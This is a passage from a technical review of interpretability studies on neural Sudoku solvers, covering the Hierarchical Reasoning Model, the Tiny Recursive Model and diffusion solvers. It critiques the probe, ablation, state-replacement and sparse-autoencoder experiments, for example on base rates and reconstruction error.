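The paper also does not establish how the house facts connect to the neurons. No weighted sum of house facts can identify every naked single, so the neurons can be fully reliable only if an earlier component turns the house facts into something closer to yes-or-no candidates. The MLPs in the middle layers could do this, but the paper analyses only the last MLP. A combined experiment could test the connection by marking a 4 as present in row 5 and recording the neuron for R5C3, whose candidates are 4 and 9. If the neuron uses the house facts, it should start to fire.

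The first three moves in Norvig's hard puzzle are all hidden singles, so naked-single neurons can't be selecting them. To find a hidden single, the network has to compare the places where one digit could go within a house. A search based on the number of candidates in one cell is poorly suited to finding neurons that do this.

On one board in the forum post, the network spread its probability over several hidden singles, including a 4 in R5C9. When the author marked a 4 as already present in column 9, the network raised the probability of the other correct moves but also proposed an illegal 4 in R5C8. It kept the row and digit but changed the cell, whereas in the naked-single example it had kept the cell and changed the digit. The network may find hidden singles by starting from a fact such as "row 5 still needs a 4", although one example is very weak evidence. It also gave some probability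 to a correct 4 in R9C7 that neither the naked-single nor the hidden-single rule could explain.

The interventions don't explain guessing either. To choose a cell to guess, the network must distinguish cells with two candidates from cells with three, and the naked-single neurons don't make that distinction. Nobody has yet published a causal test of how the network makes it, or of how it backtracks when a guess fails.

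## Interventions on recurrent Sudoku solvers

Recurrent solvers repeatedly revise a proposed answer for the whole grid. They learn from puzzles and their finished solutions instead of solver traces, so their training data doesn't show the order in which a person or program would deduce the digits.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and keeps two vectors of 512 numbers for each cell, a low-level state z_L and a high-level state z_H. Two small transformers with four layers each update them in turn:

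z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x), and z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).

Here x is the encoded puzzle, which enters again at every low-level update. One step consists of two low-level updates and then one high-level update, all done twice, which makes 24 layers of computation. The network can take up to 16 steps. After each step, an output layer turns z_H into digit scores for every cell, and training compares these scores with the solution.

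Rodrigues and Kang analysed the released version of this network, which had learned from 1,000 very hard puzzles and 1,000 rearranged copies of each. For comparison, they trained other networks of similar size. An ordinary transformer that made a single pass solved at most 0.4% of 500 test puzzles. A recurrent transformer with only one state solved 51.4%, slightly more than the HRM, so repetition seems to matter more than the division into two levels.

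### Probe scores and base rates

Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes on the vectors of 32,400 cells and tested them on another 8,100, the equivalent of 100 boards. Each probe predicts a property of a cell from that cell's vector.

| Target | z_H, first step | z_H, last step | z_L, last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current digit | 98.5% | 98.9% | 90.9% |
| Clue or blank | 99.6% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
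| Digit is correct | 71.3% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| Digit repeated in its row | 74.1% | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Digit repeated in its column | 74.1% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Digit repeated in its box | 74.0% | 87.5% | 87.1% |

The probes' correctness scores are not much better than a constant guess would get. On 1,000 puzzles, the HRM got 81.8% of cells right, so a probe that always answered "correct" would score about the same. The trained probes beat that by 0.7 and 1.5 points, and their scores varied by about as much between training runs. But the baseline depends on the puzzles. On another set in the same study, the HRM got 78.3% of cells right, which would give the probes a lead of four or five points.

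The correctness probe's rise from 71.3% to 82.5% may also come from the base rate. When Rodrigues and Kang stopped z_H from changing after the first step, cell accuracy fell 9.1 points, to about 72.7%. Since the output layer takes z_H as its input, this should be close to the network's accuracy after one step. The probe therefore scores about as well as always answering "correct" at both ends of the run.

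The violation probes may do better, but Rodrigues and Kang don't report how many cells were in violation. In a sample of 200 puzzles, the HRM failed to solve 107. If each unsolved board had 18 cells whose digit was repeated in the row, always answering "not repeated" would score 88%, the same as the probe. If each had 27 such cells, always giving that answer would score 82%. Reporting an AUC for each target would have avoided this problem.

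Rodrigues and Kang also trained nonlinear probes, with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, on the same cells. Averaged over the six targets, these scored 0.68 points higher than the linear probes on z_H and 0.08 points lower on z_L, and no target gained more than 1.9 points. This suggests that the linear probes missed little nonlinear information about these variables. However, each nonlinear probe has about 393,000 weights and was trained on only 32,400 cells, so overfitting could have hidden some of the gain.

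### Deleting the probe directions

Rodrigues and Kang then deleted the probe directions while the HRM ran, and compared the results with those from deleting the same number of random directions. On Sudoku, cell accuracy barely changed in either case. They conclude that the HRM doesn't depend causally on the directions the probes found.

The separate deletions for rows, columns and boxes are nearly the same experiment, because the violation probes' directions are so similar. Within a training run, these directions have an average cosine of about 0.95 with one another, perhaps because a wrong digit often breaks several rules at once. Two probes for the same target from different training runs are less similar, with a cosine of only about 0.71.

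### Erasing or replacing a whole state

Changes to a whole state had much larger effects. The table gives the change in cell accuracy in percentage points.

| Intervention | On z_H | On z_L |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero at every step | −19.3 | −19.3 |
| Set to zero at the 13th step only | −13.0 | −0.3 |
| Set to zero at the last step only | −26.0 | Less than 1 point lost |
| Replace with another puzzle's state at the 5th step | −60.6 | −2.3 |
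| Replace with another puzzle's state at the last step | −66.7 | −0.1 |

Zeroing either state at every step leaves accuracy at 62.5%, close to the best one-pass transformer's 61.9%. The intervention therefore seems to remove roughly the accuracy gained from the repeated steps. Rodrigues and Kang locate the developing solution in z_H, because zeroing z_L at a single step does almost no harm.

The size of these losses is hard to interpret, though. Zeroing z_H only at the last step causes a larger loss than zeroing it at every step. Some of that loss probably occurs because the intervention pairs a blank high-level state with a low-level state from late in the run, a combination that never normally occurs in the network.

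Replacing z_H with the state from another puzzle (the donor) is more informative because the new values come from a real run. The output shifted towards the donor's constraints, and even some of the target puzzle's clue cells changed. After a replacement at the last step, 11.6% of cells matched the target's solution. Two unrelated solutions would match on about 11.1% of cells (one in nine), so almost nothing of the target's solution was left.

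The replacement at the fifth step is even stronger evidence that the network uses z_H. The HRM ran for 11 more steps and received the target's clues again at each one, but only 17.7% of cells ended up correct. The high-level state evidently outweighs the clues. But this intervention replaces everything in z_H at once, so it can't show whether the network uses violations, candidates or only the digits of its current answer.

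### Sparse-autoencoder features

Rodrigues and Kang looked for a small set of important features in the HRM. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on its activations, set some features to zero and passed the reconstructed activations back to the network. Removing the 50 features with the highest activation lowered cell accuracy by 3.63 points, compared with 3.40 points for 50 random features, and the difference was not statistically significant. They take this as evidence that the computation is spread widely across the state.

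A simpler explanation is that the sparse autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the activations lowered accuracy, which can happen even if no feature is removed. Rodrigues and Kang compared their results with the unedited network and report no run with reconstruction alone.

Their count of inactive features makes this explanation more likely. Of the 2,048 features, 704 never fired and another 1,095 fired less than 0.1% of the time. A random set of 50 would contain about 44 of these and only six others. If removing six reasonably active features reduces performance as much as removing the 50 most active ones, most of the reduction probably has another cause.

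The results for other set sizes are also odd:

| Features removed | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3.08 | −2.13 |
| 32 | −12.12 | −12.37 |
| 50 | −3.63 | −3.42 |
| 64 | −3.92 | −4.44 |

These figures come from the appendix, which gives −3.42 for the random 50, while the main text gives −3.40. Removing 32 features lowered the score by about 12 points, but removing 50 lowered it by less than four. The 50 most active features should include the 32 most active, so the number of features removed can't determine the loss. Removing the most active features did significantly more harm than removing random ones only when 16 were removed.

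Rodrigues and Kang also tested whether the result came from the HRM's unusual training method, which passes gradients through only the last update of each state. They trained two new networks with the same data and random seed, one with this method and one with gradients passing through every update within a step.

| Retrained network | 50 most active features | 50 random features |
|---|---|---|
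| Standard training | −1.59 | −1.37 |
| Gradients through the whole step | −29.64 | −29.63 |

Removing the most active features again had no more effect than removing random ones, so the standard method is probably not the reason. But removing mostly inactive features caused a loss of nearly 30 points, which again suggests a reconstruction problem. The retrained networks also provide no evidence about the violation directions, because the probe deletions yielded no samples in this experiment.

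### Spread across the state, or left in place?

Replacing z_H has a large effect and deleting a direction from it has a tiny one, which fits Rodrigues and Kang's interpretation. But these results would also appear if the deletions had left the information about violations in place. Rodrigues and Kang don't report refitting a probe after the deletions, so we don't know whether a new probe could still have detected the violations.

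Their measurements suggest that it could. A probe from a second training run has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction deleted for the first, so about 70% of its length (√(1 − 0.71²)) lies outside that direction. Some of that remainder is probably noise from fitting. However, both states also carry the violation labels about equally well, so one state could supply what the experimenter deleted from the other.

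A third possibility is that the HRM revises a cell because another digit now scores higher, without checking whether the current digit is repeated.

Erasing all linearly decodable information about violations from both states at once would help separate these explanations. Steering would be a more specific test. If violations guide the revisions, moving a cell's state towards "repeated" should make the network more likely to change that cell's digit in the next step.

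None of this tests whether the HRM uses candidate sets, since Rodrigues and Kang probed only properties of the clues and the current answer. They did compare the autoencoder features with naked and hidden singles, but none of the 14 most specialised features had either kind of single as its best match, and the highest correlation with any target was 0.41. This is weak evidence against a dedicated feature for singles, and little evidence either way on whether candidates are decodable in some other form.

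The contrast with Kniazev and Fijalkow's trace-trained transformer is therefore less direct than it first appears. Their intervention set house facts to new values, which is more likely to change the output than deleting a direction, since deletion may have no effect if a copy of the information remains elsewhere.

### Sudden solutions and false answers

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the HRM's error fell gradually when averaged across puzzles. On individual puzzles, it usually fell quickly at first, stayed level for many steps, then dropped to zero almost at once. Constraint propagation might instead produce gradual improvement on each puzzle, as each step fixed a few more cells. The average probe scores also rise gradually, which could hide sudden changes on individual boards.

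A sudden change in the output doesn't rule out gradual deduction inside the network, especially since each step runs 24 layers. The failures on very easy puzzles are harder to reconcile with a general elimination rule. Ren and Liu took completed grids and blanked one row or one cell. The HRM kept a stable correct answer on only about 75% of these puzzles, and it sometimes failed even with one blank. That blank is a naked single, so finding its basic candidates would have been enough to fill it.

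These puzzles were very different from the hard ones in the training set. When Ren and Liu added partly solved versions of the training puzzles to it, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the hard test set rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. The original network may therefore have learned a procedure that worked only on boards like those it had seen.

They also found that the HRM can settle on a wrong answer and stay there. To describe such answers, they counted rule conflicts:

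E = Σ max(count(d, u) − 1, 0).

The sum runs over every house u and digit d, so a row with three 5s contributes 2. On the puzzle they mapped, the wrong answer was a shallow local minimum of E. Moving the state towards the correct answer raised the number of conflicts slightly, then reduced it to zero.

A network that worked by reducing E would need some information about violations, so a convincing erasure experiment would also test this account. Ren and Liu think it is premature to say that the HRM minimises E. They describe its behaviour as guessing, and they gave it more guesses at each puzzle by running copies with the digits relabelled, using ten versions of the network saved during training, and taking a majority vote. Together with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9%.

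Relabelling alone raised it to 73.2%. Relabelling the digits, such as by swapping all the 3s and 7s, doesn't change a puzzle's logic, so a solver that applied the rules the same way to every digit would not benefit from it.

### How a disturbance spreads between cells

In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) tested whether a change in one cell spreads mainly to cells that share its row, column or box. They added random noise to one cell's vector and measured how much the vectors of all 81 cells changed. In the HRM's high-level state, 37.4% of the total change fell within the disturbed cell's box, compared with 11.1% expected by chance.

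The box's share of the change may not reflect the box rule, because the box includes the disturbed cell itself. If this cell accounted for about 30% of the change and the rest were spread evenly over the other cells, the box would still receive 37%. In an appendix, Miyanishi and Morimura left out the disturbed cell and grouped the others by whether they shared a row, column or box with it. The effects of noise were then close to chance for all three. Removing individual sparse-autoencoder features gave the same result.

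The network's calculated response to extremely small changes did show traces of the rules. In the low-level state, about 25% of a cell's influence on other cells went to those in the same column but a different box, more than three times the 7.5% expected by chance. The connections between cells therefore partly reflect the puzzle's structure, but random noise doesn't reveal it. Noise has no particular meaning in Sudoku. Replacing one cell's vector with that of a cell holding a different digit would allow a clearer prediction, because only the cell's 20 peers should lose that digit as a candidate.

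### The Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network that updates both states. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), which introduced the TRM, shows one Sudoku example in which the high-level state translates directly into the predicted digits but the low-level state gives no sensible grid. The low-level state may still encode the digits, since Rodrigues and Kang's trained probes decoded them from the HRM's low-level state with 90.9% accuracy.

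Researchers disagree about whether two states are needed. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites several analyses in which single-state networks did about as well as the HRM, but notes that the TRM lost 15.5 points on very hard Sudoku puzzles with only one state.

Published work on the TRM has mostly studied how its state changes rather than candidates. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* used sparse autoencoders and described the network as forming initial hypotheses about the puzzle. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* ran a version with attention for 512 steps instead of the usual 16, which raised the share of puzzles solved from 59.2% to 87.5%. In 99.3% of the puzzles solved after step 16, the high-level state changed more at the solving step than at any earlier one. This suggests a sudden reorganisation, as Ren and Liu's curves do.

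The same experiments show why it matters when one intervenes on a recurrent network. After the model solved a puzzle, a small push in the most sensitive direction grew at first but died out within 16 steps in this version of the TRM. It lasted longer in a version without attention. If the HRM behaves similarly, deleting a direction early in the run could have an effect that disappears before the final answer. Recording the output after every step would reveal that effect.

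A behavioural test can show how much deduction a network does between outputs. The smaller of the two recurrent networks in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* solved 80% of the boards in the first of its 32 stages. If one of these boards takes several rounds of singles to solve, the network must either do all of them in that stage or reach the answer some other way.

### Diffusion-based solvers

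A diffusion model learns to recover solutions from corrupted versions, then solves a new puzzle by starting from noise and correcting it repeatedly. In *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning*, Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues (2026) added a hidden memory that persists between corrections. Their network restricts attention to cells that share a house, so the rules partly determine its connections. The network solved 99.90% of very hard puzzles within 10,000 steps.

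They tested the memory by changing it halfway through a 400-step run, with the noise held at its maximum:

| Change at step 200 | Puzzles solved by step 400 |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| Replace the visible board with noise | 96.8% |
| Set the memory to zero | 91.2% |
| Move each cell's memory to a different cell | 56.1% |
| Shuffle all the numbers in the memory | 2.4% |

The visible board hardly matters in this setting because it is mostly noise. Erasing the memory lowers the score by only about five points, perhaps because 200 steps are often enough to start again. Putting memories in the wrong cells does far more harm, so the network clearly uses information tied to particular cells. Like the HRM's donor experiment, these changes affect too much at once to show what that information is, and Drozdova and colleagues did not probe the memory for candidates.

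In *Binary Discrete Diffusion*, Casado Noguerales, von Rütte and colleagues (2026) instead represent each cell's visible state as a set of possible digits. During training, they start from the solution and randomly add wrong digits to the sets. In one version, they also remove correct ones. Halfway through this process, the sets in that version still contain the correct digit in 75% of cells and include two wrong digits per cell on average. The sets don't follow the rules of Sudoku, since a wrong digit can appear even if a peer already holds it. The network has to learn from finished solutions which digits to remove or restore.

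The network depends on these sets by design, as the Lattice Deduction Transformer does, because each correction starts from them. Comparing the two versions is more informative about the solving method. The first version could only remove digits, like a human player crossing out candidates, while the second could also restore digits it had removed. The second version did better on very hard puzzles.
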